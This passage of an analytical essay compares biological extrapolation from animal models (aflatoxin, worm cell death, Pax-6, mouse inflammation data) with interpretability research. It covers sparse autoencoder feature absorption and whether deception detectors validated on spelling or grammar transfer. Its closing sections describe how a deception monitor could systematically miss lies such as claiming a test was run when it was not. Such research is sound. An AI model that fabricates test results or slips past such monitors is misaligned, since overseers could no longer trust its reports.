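The natural remedy is to check that the same mechanism is at work in the stand-in and the target. Steel points out that this seems to lead in a circle, known as the *extrapolator's circle*. Extrapolation is worthwhile only when researchers are seriously limited in what they can learn from the target directly. But to show that the stand-in is suitable, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works, which would make the stand-in unnecessary. LaFollette and Shanks had similarly objected that only tests on humans could establish their third condition, and that the main reason for using animals was to avoid those tests.

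One response is to treat a stand-in's suitability as another empirical hypothesis. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, attributes this view to Francesco Guala. Steel objects that it doesn't remove the circularity, since researchers often use a stand-in because they can't test the hypothesis in the target.

Steel's own answer is that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it concerns the right stages of the process. His method, *comparative process tracing*, has three steps. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the stand-in. They then identify the stages where the stand-in and the target are likely to differ in ways that would change the result. Finally, they compare the two at those stages, preferably the later ones.

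Late stages are informative because comparing them can make earlier comparisons unnecessary. Suppose a toxin X causes a disease Y through the chain X → A → B → C → Y, and every route from X to Y passes through C. Any difference at A or B that matters for Y must then show up at C. For example, rats might convert 50 per cent of a dose into its active form and absorb 80 per cent of that into their liver cells, while people convert 80 per cent and absorb 50. In both species, 4 of every 10 units reach the cells, so a researcher who measures the amount there only has to compare what happens after that. But if people have a second route to the disease that bypasses C, a match at C shows much less.

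Steel also proves that a successful comparison can establish the direction of an effect in the target population. If X raises the chance of Y in the stand-in, and no route from X to Y works against the others, then X also raises the chance of Y in the target population, as long as some of its members have the mechanism intact. The result does not give the size of the effect. Russo adds that it does not establish the mechanism in the target either, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

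### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and human cells

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that grow on food. It causes cancer in rats. People who are exposed to it have a higher risk of cancer, but this is only a correlation, and a trial that gave people aflatoxin would be unethical. In the experiments Steel draws on, mice did not develop cancer. Researchers therefore needed to know whether people are more like rats or more like mice, and they compared the process at several stages, as Trott recounts:

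1. The body first converts aflatoxin into other compounds. This happens in a similar way in all three species, and faster in mice. Anyone who compared only this stage might have expected mice to be the most vulnerable.
2. A second set of reactions can make the products harmless. Mice do this extremely well, while rats and humans do not.
3. In the livers of living rats, what remains binds to DNA at guanine, one of the four bases. Human cells in a dish had even more of this binding than rat cells, and rats were closer to them than mice were.
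4. Cells with this damage replace guanine–cytosine pairs with adenine–thymine pairs unusually often. Researchers found this in living rats, and in bacteria and human cells in a dish.
5. Rats exposed to aflatoxin had the same mutations in activated oncogenes, which are genes that help to cause cancer. Unexposed rats did not.

The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model for humans. They avoided the circle because studying human cells gave them some access to the target without exposing anyone to aflatoxin. Human cells had more DNA binding than rat cells, so the effect in rats might even be a lower bound on the effect in people. LaFollette and Shanks, who criticize extrapolation, also cite evidence that aflatoxin's effects are more alike in rats and monkeys than in rats and mice.

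One weak point, as Trott notes, is that the DNA binding study compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so the difference might come from the dish rather than the species. Testing rat cells in a dish as well would help to settle this.

The other doubt concerns the mice. Studies going back to 1972 report that aflatoxin causes cancer in infant mice. Perhaps young mice have not yet developed the adults' protective reactions. The second stage would then still explain why adults are resistant, but this needs checking. Either way, the argument from rats to humans is unaffected, because it depends on how closely those two species match. The doubt does weaken aflatoxin as a demonstration of comparative process tracing. The method was supposed to have shown that rats are a good stand-in for humans and mice a bad one, but mice may get the disease after all.

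### Four strategies in drug research

Process tracing requires a lot of knowledge that drug researchers often lack when they have to make decisions. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares process tracing with three other strategies. The crudest is enumerative induction, in which researchers try a drug on many species and, if it works in all of them, expect it to work in humans. They don't need to understand the mechanism, but they also can't tell whether humans will be an exception.

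Phylogenetic reasoning, which Rosa and Seibel applied to the colossal squid, is inference from common ancestry. It works best for parts of a mechanism, such as a receptor on a cell. It is less reliable for predicting effects on the whole animal, because humans may have another mechanism that hides or reverses the effect. Philosophers call this *masking*.

Researchers tested the antibody TGN1412 on monkeys because the part of its receptor that lies outside the cell has the same sequence in monkeys and humans. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose at which monkeys had shown no harm, and all six had a severe immune reaction. A later study suggested that the monkeys didn't react this way because the type of cell that drove the reaction in humans doesn't have the receptor in monkeys. The researchers were right that the receptor was similar in both species, but they hadn't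 established that it was on the same cells.

Robustness reasoning also uses many species, but its strength depends on how they differ. Suppose each of two species has a 20 per cent chance of giving a misleading result. The chance that both mislead is 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) if their peculiarities are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if the same peculiarity misleads in both, in which case the second species adds no evidence. Early cholesterol research used roughly this reasoning. Feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and once the same result had appeared in enough dissimilar species, a peculiarity of rabbits was no longer a good explanation.

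Exceptions like the rats and dogs in the cholesterol experiments can be valuable if someone explains them. When researchers first tested compactin, the first statin, on rats, it barely changed their blood cholesterol, and the company developing it largely dropped it. Akira Endo, who had discovered compactin, kept working and found that rat livers respond by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. This suggested that compactin would work in species without that response, and it did in dogs and monkeys. If spelling is an unusually bad case for SAEs, their failure on first letters could mislead researchers as the rat result did.

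*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* ranks the strategies by how directly they show that the mechanisms are similar, so process tracing ranks high and enumerative induction ranks low. How much similarity researchers need depends on the claim. Yeast makes a relative of cholesterol by similar chemical steps, so studying it has taught researchers about statins' side effects within cells, but it would not help them find out whether a patient will avoid a heart attack. Claims about the exact size or timing of an effect also need better evidence than claims that the effect exists.

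Jeremy Howick and colleagues have argued that biological mechanisms are too complex, and too poorly understood, to support most extrapolation. The reply in the pharmacology paper is that researchers have already seen an effect in an animal and use what they know about mechanisms to judge whether it will recur in another species, so they aren't relying on mechanisms alone. This is a fair point, but TGN1412 was also tested in animals, and the results didn't predict the harm it did to people.

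### What could take the place of ancestry in a network

In 2021 the philosopher Hardalupas argued that artificial networks' lack of shared evolutionary history with animals undermines their use as model organisms for studying minds and behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, a mouse belongs to a definite group with a shared history, which limits the species and features to which results from mice can extend. A network belongs to no such group, so researchers have no principled way to say which organisms its results apply to. Hardalupas concludes that networks are better seen as Krogh organisms, which are useful for a particular problem but a poor basis for generalising.

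That argument is about inferences from networks to living things. Shared ancestry helps biologists extrapolate between species because it causes the species to be alike in the respects biologists care about. Two concepts inside a single network share weights, much of their training and often the interpretability tool used to study them. These common factors might make an inference from one concept to the other seem safer, but they support it only if they cause the concepts to be alike in the respects being studied.

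Common descent supports inferences about one trait in two species because both species inherited it from the same earlier version. It doesn't support inferences between two traits just because they share a genome, and no biologist would infer how an animal's eye works from its liver. For the same reason, shared weights don't justify extrapolating between two representations in a model, even though the model uses the same weights to process a sentence about keys and a sentence that contains a lie. The equivalent of common descent in a network would be two representations that developed from a single earlier one. For instance, a model might first learn to represent false statements in general and later develop separate representations of lies and honest mistakes. Researchers could look for such a split in snapshots saved during training. A common origin is plausible for two kinds of lie, but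 it's hard to see what common origin grammatical number and deception could have.

Models can have something much closer to real ancestry through their weights. If a developer trains two chatbots from the same base model, both start with a copy of its weights, and a representation in that base model may survive in both. This is a reason to expect a finding about deception in one chatbot to hold in the other, but not a reason to expect a finding about grammar to hold for deception.

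A shared training objective is a weaker reason to extrapolate than a shared ancestor. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, and this may push them to represent many concepts in a similar form. But an objective is more like a selection pressure, and the same pressure can produce different mechanisms. LaFollette and Shanks note that birds and mammals both saturate their blood with oxygen but have lungs that differ considerably in structure. The pressure may also differ between concepts. Grammatical number helps a model predict verbs in ordinary text, whereas strategic deception might owe more to later training that rewards the model for completing tasks.

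The shared tool is the best of the three candidates, but only for claims about the tool. Part of the cause of absorption is in the SAE itself, so it is present again when researchers train another one. A shared tool is much less useful for showing that the model represents two concepts similarly. A linear probe returns a direction whatever labels it is trained on, so the directions found for number and deception may partly reflect the choice of probe.

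Researchers who want to extrapolate a success from number to deception therefore have to look for circumstantial evidence like Hodgkin and Huxley's, who could point to coarse similarities across frogs, crustaceans and algae before they proposed that the detailed mechanism was the same. Even to establish coarse similarities, researchers would need some trustworthy labelled cases of deception.

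## What carried over from flies, worms and mice, and what did not

Biologists have been extrapolating between species for more than a century, with mixed results. The genes that make a worm's cells die have close counterparts in people, and a mouse gene can make a fly grow extra eyes. But very few of the treatments that researchers test on animals become approved medicines.

### Cell death in worms

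Animals get rid of unwanted cells through programmed cell death, in which a cell destroys itself through a sequence of steps. Cancers typically block this process. Biologists first identified the core components of the process in the worm *C. elegans*, and *Caenorhabditis elegans for research on cancer hallmarks* (2023) gives two reasons why the worm made this easier. The worm is transparent and its cells die in the same pattern every time, so researchers could watch individual deaths. It can also survive without programmed cell death, so they could breed mutants in which the process failed. The second reason might have been a reason for caution, since an animal that can survive without a process might run it differently from one that needs it.

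Four genes do most of the work. *The pro-apoptotic function of the C. elegans BCL-2 homolog CED-9* (2024) describes the standard account of how their proteins interact:

1. In a healthy cell, the protein CED-9 holds another protein, CED-4, at the mitochondria, which keeps it inactive.
2. In a cell that is due to die, a third protein, EGL-1, binds to CED-9 and changes its shape, so that CED-9 releases CED-4.
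3. CED-4 moves to the membrane around the nucleus and activates CED-3, the enzyme that carries out the killing.

Breeding experiments support this order. The offspring of worms without a working *ced-9* gene die, presumably because too many of their cells die. Worms that also lack *ced-4* or *ced-3* survive, as expected if those genes act after *ced-9*.

Human cells contain relatives of all four proteins, including BCL-2, which is related to CED-9. At the start of the 1990s, biologists knew that BCL-2 regulated cell death in mammals, but not how. In *Prevention of programmed cell death in Caenorhabditis elegans by human bcl-2*, Vaux, Weissman and Kim (1992) put the human gene into worms and found that fewer cells died. They took this as a sign that the mechanism was the same in both species.

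They were right about the overall scheme but not about all of its parts. Mammalian BCL-2 stops mitochondria from leaking cytochrome c, a protein that APAF-1 (the relative of CED-4) needs before it can activate the killing enzymes. It does not work by holding on to APAF-1. The protein families and the order in which they act carried over from worms to people, but this physical contact did not. The three steps also oversimplify CED-9. Losing it can make a partial failure of cell death worse, so it sometimes helps cells to die.

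Studying worms did not reveal what too much BCL-2 would do to a whole mammal. *The BCL-2 protein family* (2025) recounts that only 5 to 10 per cent of mice engineered to overproduce it developed lymphoma in their first year. Unexpectedly, many of the mice developed a fatal autoimmune disease resembling lupus. Programmed cell death normally removes immune cells that attack the body's own tissues, and later work traced the disease to these cells. Worms don't have them, so nobody could have discovered this effect by studying worms.

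### Body plans and eyes in flies

Hox genes control which structures grow on which part of an animal's body. When researchers switched on the Hox gene *Antennapedia* throughout a fruit fly, legs grew in place of its antennae. Mice have clusters of similar genes, and putting one of them, *HoxB6*, into flies had the same effect. *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene* (Halder, Callaerts and Gehring, 1995) describes these results as background to a similar experiment on eyes.

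Flies with a damaged *eyeless* gene have small eyes or none. Damage to the matching gene in mice, *Pax-6*, or to the human version also reduces the eyes. In the two regions that bind to DNA, the fly and mammalian proteins are 94 and 90 per cent identical, and the gene is active in the developing eye in both flies and mice. This evidence showed that these animals need the gene to make eyes, but not that the gene could start eye development.

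Halder and colleagues therefore switched on *eyeless* in parts of the fly where it is normally off. They tried about twenty lines of flies, and only three produced adults that could be examined. In the line they studied most closely, every fly raised at 25°C grew extra eye tissue on its wings, legs and antennae. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. They then did the same with the mouse gene, which also produced eyes.

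The mouse gene produced fly eyes, with facets. Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in building a fly's eye, and only one of them had come from the mouse. The gene's role as a switch carried over, but the kind of eye it switched on depended on the host. The experiment did not show that mice and flies build their eyes in the same way, and in fact they build them very differently.

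Moving a part between species is stronger evidence of shared function than resemblance, because the part is less likely to pass that test by accident. Genes with a common ancestor usually have similar sequences, whether or not they still do the same job. If *Pax-6* had lost the ability to start an eye, its sequence might have looked much the same, but the flies would not have grown eyes on their legs.

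Some genes fail the test. *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm* tested three versions of Pax6 in flies whose own copy was defective. The fly and mouse versions restored normal eyes. The tubeworm version did not, and the flies died as pupae without heads. A failure like this is harder to interpret than a success, since the tubeworm's gene may need other molecules that a fly doesn't have.

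Researchers can run a similar test on a language model. Suppose they find a direction that separates lies from honest answers when the model is told to lie. If the same direction also separates them when the model lies for its own ends, the two kinds of lying resemble each other in that respect. A test closer to what Halder and colleagues did would check whether adding the direction to the activations in the second setting makes the model lie, and whether subtracting it makes the model honest. Even if both worked, that would not show that the model lies in the same way in both settings.

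### Two analyses of the same mouse data

Cell death and eyes are cases where a part carried over. It is harder to tell whether a whole disease does, and biologists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every one had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, asked whether reliance on mouse models was partly the reason. They had measurements of gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and 4 healthy volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared these with measurements from mice that researchers had injured, burned or given the toxin.

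They selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people, and found 4,918 with a measured mouse counterpart. They took each gene's largest change in each condition and compared these changes between conditions using R², which runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. R² was 0.91 between injured and burned patients, but at most 0.09 between any human condition and any mouse model. About 47 to 63 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction in mice and people, when chance would give 50. Gene activity recovered within four days in mice, but took one to six months or more in patients.

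Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the data using only genes that had changed significantly in both species. They reported correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 between the species, with 77 to 93 per cent of the genes changing in the same direction.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic. Seok and colleagues reported R², the square of the Pearson correlation R, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Takao and Miyakawa's headline figures are Spearman correlations, which compare the genes' ranks instead of the sizes of their changes. *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Medical Xpress, 2014), a press release from Miyakawa's university, gives R for both analyses, which allows a fairer comparison. The R² row below gives the squares of those values.

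| | Seok and colleagues | Takao and Miyakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Genes included | Changed in humans | Changed in both species |
| Pearson R, mouse and human | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.59 |
| R² | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Changed in the same direction | 55 to 61% | 77 to 93% |

The gap is smaller than the two titles suggest but still large, and most of it comes from how the genes are selected. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. Of these, 200 also change clearly in mice, 170 of them in the same direction as in patients. The other 800 hardly change in mice, so their measured direction is mostly noise, and about 400 of them match by chance. The first method counts all 1,000 genes and gives (170 + 400) / 1,000, or 57 per cent. The second counts only the 200 and gives 170 / 200, or 85 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of the human response appears in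 mice, while the second measures how often genes that change clearly in both species change in the same direction.

Selection alone doesn't explain Takao and Miyakawa's result, because if the species were unrelated, about half of the genes that changed in both would have changed in opposite directions. But this selection requires human data. A researcher who has only mouse data doesn't know which of the genes that changed in mice also change in patients, which is the extrapolator's circle again. When Seok and colleagues started instead from the genes that responded in mice, the correlations for the mouse data rose only slightly, to at most 0.22.

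*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016), a third analysis of the data, is more useful than the other two. It compared whole pathways (groups of genes that work together) and used all the measured genes instead of setting a cut-off. Pathway activity matched significantly in 96 per cent of comparisons between two human datasets, 57 per cent of those between a human and a mouse dataset, and 47 per cent of those between two mouse datasets.

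The mouse models differed greatly in how well they matched the human datasets. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or infected by puncturing the gut, matched most of them well. Mice given a bacterial toxin by mouth did not match them at all. When Weidner and colleagues applied Takao and Miyakawa's selection to more of the datasets, 121 of 137 comparisons were significant, so the method could hardly distinguish good models from bad ones.

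Inflammation may also be an unusually hard case. Mice tolerate it far better than people do: Seok and colleagues report that a dose of bacterial toxin about a million times smaller than the one that kills most mice can send a person into shock. The patients' burns also typically covered about half the body, compared with a quarter for the mice. UC San Diego's *Of Mice, Not Men*, on a survey of 100 types of mouse cell and tissue, describes core genetic programs as largely conserved but reports that mice and humans often regulate similar genes differently. These differences cluster in particular pathways, including the immune system. Checking the mouse on cell division, for example, would have given a biologist little warning of the immune differences, and checking an interpretability tool on grammar may give just as little warning of failures on deception.

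### From animal tests to approved treatments

Individual cases can't show how often extrapolation works, because people remember the striking ones. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) estimates an overall rate from 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent had reached a randomised trial, and 5 per cent had gained approval.

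The rate varied a lot between fields. Three of the 15 cancer treatments gained approval, but none of the 16 for mental illness did, and only about 1 per cent of the 166 for circulatory diseases. Ineichen and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to review translation in fields where some treatments have already succeeded, so the true rate could be lower.

They also report 86 per cent "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 treatments, they divided the share of human studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were, and the average ratio was 0.86. This doesn't mean that animal and human results agreed for 86 per cent of treatments, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Suppose one drug succeeds in 80 per cent of animal studies and 40 per cent of human ones, a ratio of 0.5, and another does the reverse,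 a ratio of 2. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios, they give exactly 1, even though the animal results were a poor guide to the human results for both drugs.

Even when animal studies and early human studies really do agree, few treatments may be approved. The standards of regulators and large trials may be so strict that some useful treatments fail to meet them. Animal studies and early trials may also share weaknesses. Many lack randomisation, or blinding, which keeps the people who measure the results from knowing who received the treatment. If poorly designed studies report a benefit from a useless drug 60 per cent of the time in both rats and patients, the ratio of the two rates is 1, which indicates perfect agreement, but the drug still fails in a rigorous trial.

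Ineichen and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their data fit it. The share of positive results was 79 per cent in animal studies, 62 per cent in clinical studies overall and 50 per cent in randomised trials. They also discuss a review of 37 stroke treatments, which found that the benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials and again in large trials. The same thing could happen in interpretability. If a careless choice of examples makes a test on grammar and a test on artificial lies both too easy, a detector that passes both is very weak evidence of transfer.

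Approval is also an imperfect measure of whether animals predicted the human result. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, a review of 86 works that cite the 5 per cent figure, notes that a treatment can fail because its developer runs out of money or cannot manufacture it. Sueur still thinks that animals predict human results poorly, and favours replacing them. One of Sueur's main arguments is that if bad studies were the whole problem, better ones should translate better, yet more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects. But effects should shrink when a bias that exaggerated them is removed, and the smaller effects may well be closer to those in people. To settle this, researchers would need to compare how well rigorous and careless animal studies predict the same human trials.

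Newer figures for a single field are no more encouraging. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents, and found evidence that 20 per cent had led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached trials and had enough data to classify, only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs approved for the condition studied in the animals. Another 29, including statins, had approval for a different condition, so counting them as successes of the rodent research would be misleading.

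A success rate also depends on which treatments are counted in the total. *Animal to human translation* (2019), a review of earlier estimates, describes a follow-up of 101 articles that had announced promising treatments based on animal data. Researchers tested 16 of the treatments in clinical trials, and 12 had a positive result. That is 75 per cent of the treatments tested, or 12 per cent of those announced.

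### Uniform animals and humanised mice

Most animal research uses a handful of species, and a peculiarity of one of them can affect a whole field. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people. Ineichen and colleagues recount that it also had a severe side effect in people, which the animal studies could not detect because rodents don't carry the virus that causes it. Sueur mentions that laboratory rodents seldom develop the spontaneous tumours that occur in dogs, so pet dogs with cancer can help answer some questions that mice can't.

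Laboratories narrow the sample further by standardising the animals. Researchers often use mice from one inbred strain, of the same age and in identical cages, because small effects are easier to detect when little else varies. But they can't tell whether an effect depends on those conditions. Stroke researchers have often tested treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas many stroke patients are old and have several other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and patients after about 19.4 minutes. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (2023) raises a similar doubt about the inflammation dispute, in which both sides compared varied patients with nearly identical mice.

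One remedy is to vary the conditions, for instance by repeating an experiment in several laboratories. According to Ineichen and colleagues, drugs that work across diverse laboratory settings tend to do better in people. Template sentences in interpretability are like an inbred strain. They make a circuit much easier to find, but a circuit found only in sentences about Anna and Tom may not be the one the model uses elsewhere.

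Researchers can also make the stand-in more like the target. A *humanised mouse* carries human genes, cells or tissue. In a common version, researchers give human blood stem cells to a mouse with almost no immune system, and these develop into human immune cells. They can then test a drug on human cells inside a living animal without risk to a person. In principle this could help with cases like the antibody TGN1412, where the monkeys' receptor was similar to the human one but not on the same cells as in humans.

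Humanised mice have an incomplete human immune system, because the human cells grow among mouse tissues and don't respond normally to some mouse signals. The host also limited the eye experiment, where the mouse gene could only produce what a fly was able to build. Language models that researchers train to deceive are a similar compromise, because their deception is real in some sense but was produced artificially.

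### What separated the successes from the failures

These cases are too few, and too famous, to yield a statistical law. They do suggest what to look for.

The clearest successes involved a mechanism that evolution had conserved, and biologists had evidence of this beyond a general similarity between the species. Before anyone put *Pax-6* into a fly, they knew that the gene's sequence, its effects when damaged and its activity in the embryo matched across species. The inflammation researchers had much less evidence. Mice and people both become inflamed after a burn, but different mechanisms can produce similar outcomes, as with phenol. Grammatical number and deception don't even have similar outcomes.

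The level of description mattered just as much. BCL-2 and its relatives prevent cell death in both worms and people, but the mechanism, binding the next protein in the pathway, holds only in worms. Pathways gave a clearer picture of inflammation than single genes did. But general claims carry over more easily partly because they are less specific, and a doctor choosing a dose needs the details. Interpretability has the same trade-off. The claim that models represent many concepts as directions is more likely to hold for deception than the claim that a probe at layer 12 will find it, but only the second would show a developer where to look.

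Checking some stage of the human process directly also made a large difference. Vaux and colleagues used the human gene, and the toxicologists who studied aflatoxin compared its effects in human cells. Drug developers often check their results in people only after years of work on animals alone. Seok and colleagues' blood samples came from a few hundred patients and didn't show how inflammation works, but they were enough for Weidner and colleagues to work out which mouse models resembled the human disease.

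## The first-letter spelling test and feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption by checking SAE latents against a complete list of the words that start with each letter. They released their study in 2024 and revised it for NeurIPS in 2025.

### The task and the reference probe

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. The model did this well for both short and long tokens, so the information had to be in its activations. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict the first letter from the activations at the word's own token, using 80 per cent of the tokens for fitting and the rest for testing.

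The probes served as a reference for the SAE latents. Both receive the same activations, so if a probe can detect that a word starts with S and a latent can't, the fault is in the SAE.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models. They differ in *width*, the number of latents (about 16,000 or 65,000 here), and in *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

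For each letter, Chanin and colleagues chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly. As a check, they also tried *k-sparse probing*, which fits a classifier that may use only the k most helpful latents. With k = 1, which picks a single latent, the results were nearly identical.

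### What the latents caught and missed

No SAE matched the probes. How a latent fell short depended mostly on L0. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall.

No single L0 was best for every letter. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while other letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. Anyone who tuned an SAE on letters and then used it to look for deception would therefore have to guess which L0 to use, since nobody knows how often a model represents deception.

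Some of the missed words were due to *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace one general latent. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to stand for L fired only on words with a lowercase l, and a second latent covered words with a capital L. Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 raised the F1 score for L by about 0.08, compared with under 0.01 for a letter without a split. Chanin and colleagues counted any gain above 0.03 as a split. This splitting is harmless because the two latents together cover L, and their top examples show what each one does.

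The S latent looked like a good detector, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". The probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent fired instead, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent typically does on the words it fires on. It therefore added about the same amount of the S direction, so the SAE's reconstruction still contained the information that the word starts with S.

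To find out whether the model used that information, Chanin and colleagues switched latents off one at a time (*ablation*). They measured how far the model's raw score for the correct letter, S, exceeded its average score for the other 25 letters. Switching off the "short" latent reduced this gap far more than switching off any other latent. They then removed only the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the latent carried the word's spelling as well as its meaning.

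The gaps also limit what researchers can do by editing latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, but the averages hid large differences between words. The edit changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Someone who turned off a "deception" latent to make a model honest might get similarly uneven results.

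### Counting absorbed tokens

One word proves little, so Chanin and colleagues defined a rate that they could compute for every letter and SAE:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the latent or latents that stand for the letter, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. Estimate for each of these tokens how much switching off each latent would reduce the correct letter's lead.
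4. Count the token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S words correctly, the S latents do not fire on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass the last step. The rate is then 60/1,000, or 6 per cent, and the other 90 misses have some other cause. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and judged that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

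In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption increased with width and sparsity but showed no obvious pattern by layer. Every design they tried showed some absorption, including SAEs they trained themselves on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption rates can be high. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 0.49 on Gemma 2 2B for a common type of SAE with an L0 of 40.

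The original absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of not firing. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has moved the spelling information from the word's token to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word's token no longer has an effect. *SAEBench* therefore drops the ablation step and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This version works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the latent's information.

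### Why sparsity favours absorption

A small calculation shows where the gaps come from. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and n the direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for most S words is s. The activation for "snake" is s + n, because "snake" always starts with S.

An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs "snake" by setting both latents to 1, for a total of 2. It could instead use a single latent for the combination, with direction (s + n)/√2, which is s + n scaled to length 1. This latent needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct s + n. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the standard sparsity penalty increases with the sum of the latents' values, so it favours the combined latent.

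| Word | Separate latents: S, snake | Sum | With absorption: S, combined | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| snake | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

For this to work, the S latent has to fire on "sun" but not on "snake", even though the activations for both words contain s. This is possible because an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. If the encoder reads along s − n, "sun" gives s · (s − n) = 1 and "snake" gives (s + n) · (s − n) = 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder direction can still be exactly s, so a researcher who compared only that direction with the probe's would find a perfect match and miss the latent's failure to fire on "snake".

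The average reduction may be very small. If "snake" makes up one in a hundred S words, the average sum falls from 1.01 to about 1.004. But the reconstruction is equally good either way, so nothing in the training objective counteracts the reduction.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the combined direction need not have length 1, so the sum for "snake" falls from 2 to 1. They let absorption vary by degrees, from δ = 0 for none to δ = 1 for complete. The expected sum is

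p_both × (2 − δ) + p_S

where p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_S the probability that only the general one is. The cost falls steadily as δ rises, provided the two features ever occur together, so training can drift into absorption without having to cross a barrier.

Some SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead limit how many latents can be active. This creates much the same incentive for absorption, since combining two latents frees a place for a third. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE of this type on 12 artificial features, one of which occurred only alongside another, and found a clear absorption pattern between those two.

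In other artificial data, the strength of the general feature varied slightly, and its latent often fired weakly instead of going silent when the specific feature was also present. With both features at full strength, the latent took a value of 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was present alone. It shut off completely when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another experiment, the specific feature came with the general one 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. The general latent then dropped to 0.67 when both were present. So some absorption can occur even if the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one, but these exceptions weaken the absorption.

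### What the argument assumes about deception

In the revised paper, Chanin and colleagues conclude that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy. Suppose s in the calculation above stands for deception and n for one kind of it, such as deliberately claiming to have run a software test that was never run. The general deception latent would then not fire on this kind of lie. The latent that fired instead might seem, from its top examples, to be about software testing, just as the absorbing latent for "short" seemed to be only about that word.

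The missed cases would also all be of the same kind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 deceptive conversations involve invented test results. A monitor that watched only the general latent could catch at most the other 700. Checking several messages from the same conversation might help if the misses were random, but it wouldn't help here.

But this prediction depends on the model having a general direction for deception that is active whenever it deceives. If the model's lies have no more in common internally than the discovered attacks of the chess program described earlier, there is no general feature to absorb.

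The argument also assumes that the narrower features imply the general one. This is true of spelling, since "short" always starts with S, but very few topics or actions are always deceptive. A model that claims to have run a test usually has, and when it hasn't, it may sometimes be honestly mistaken. A latent for "says the test passed" would therefore activate mostly without deception, and the SAE would gain little by including deception in it. Absorption needs a narrower feature that already includes the intent to mislead, such as "is inventing a test result". Whether models have features that specific is unknown, and this weakens the argument more than anything unusual about spelling does.

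The SAE must also have learned the features in question. SAEs are usually trained on activations from ordinary web text, where lies in fiction and news are common but examples of a model deceiving its user are rare or absent. If a kind of deception is too rare in the training data for the SAE to learn a latent for it, the SAE may miss it for that reason and not because of absorption.

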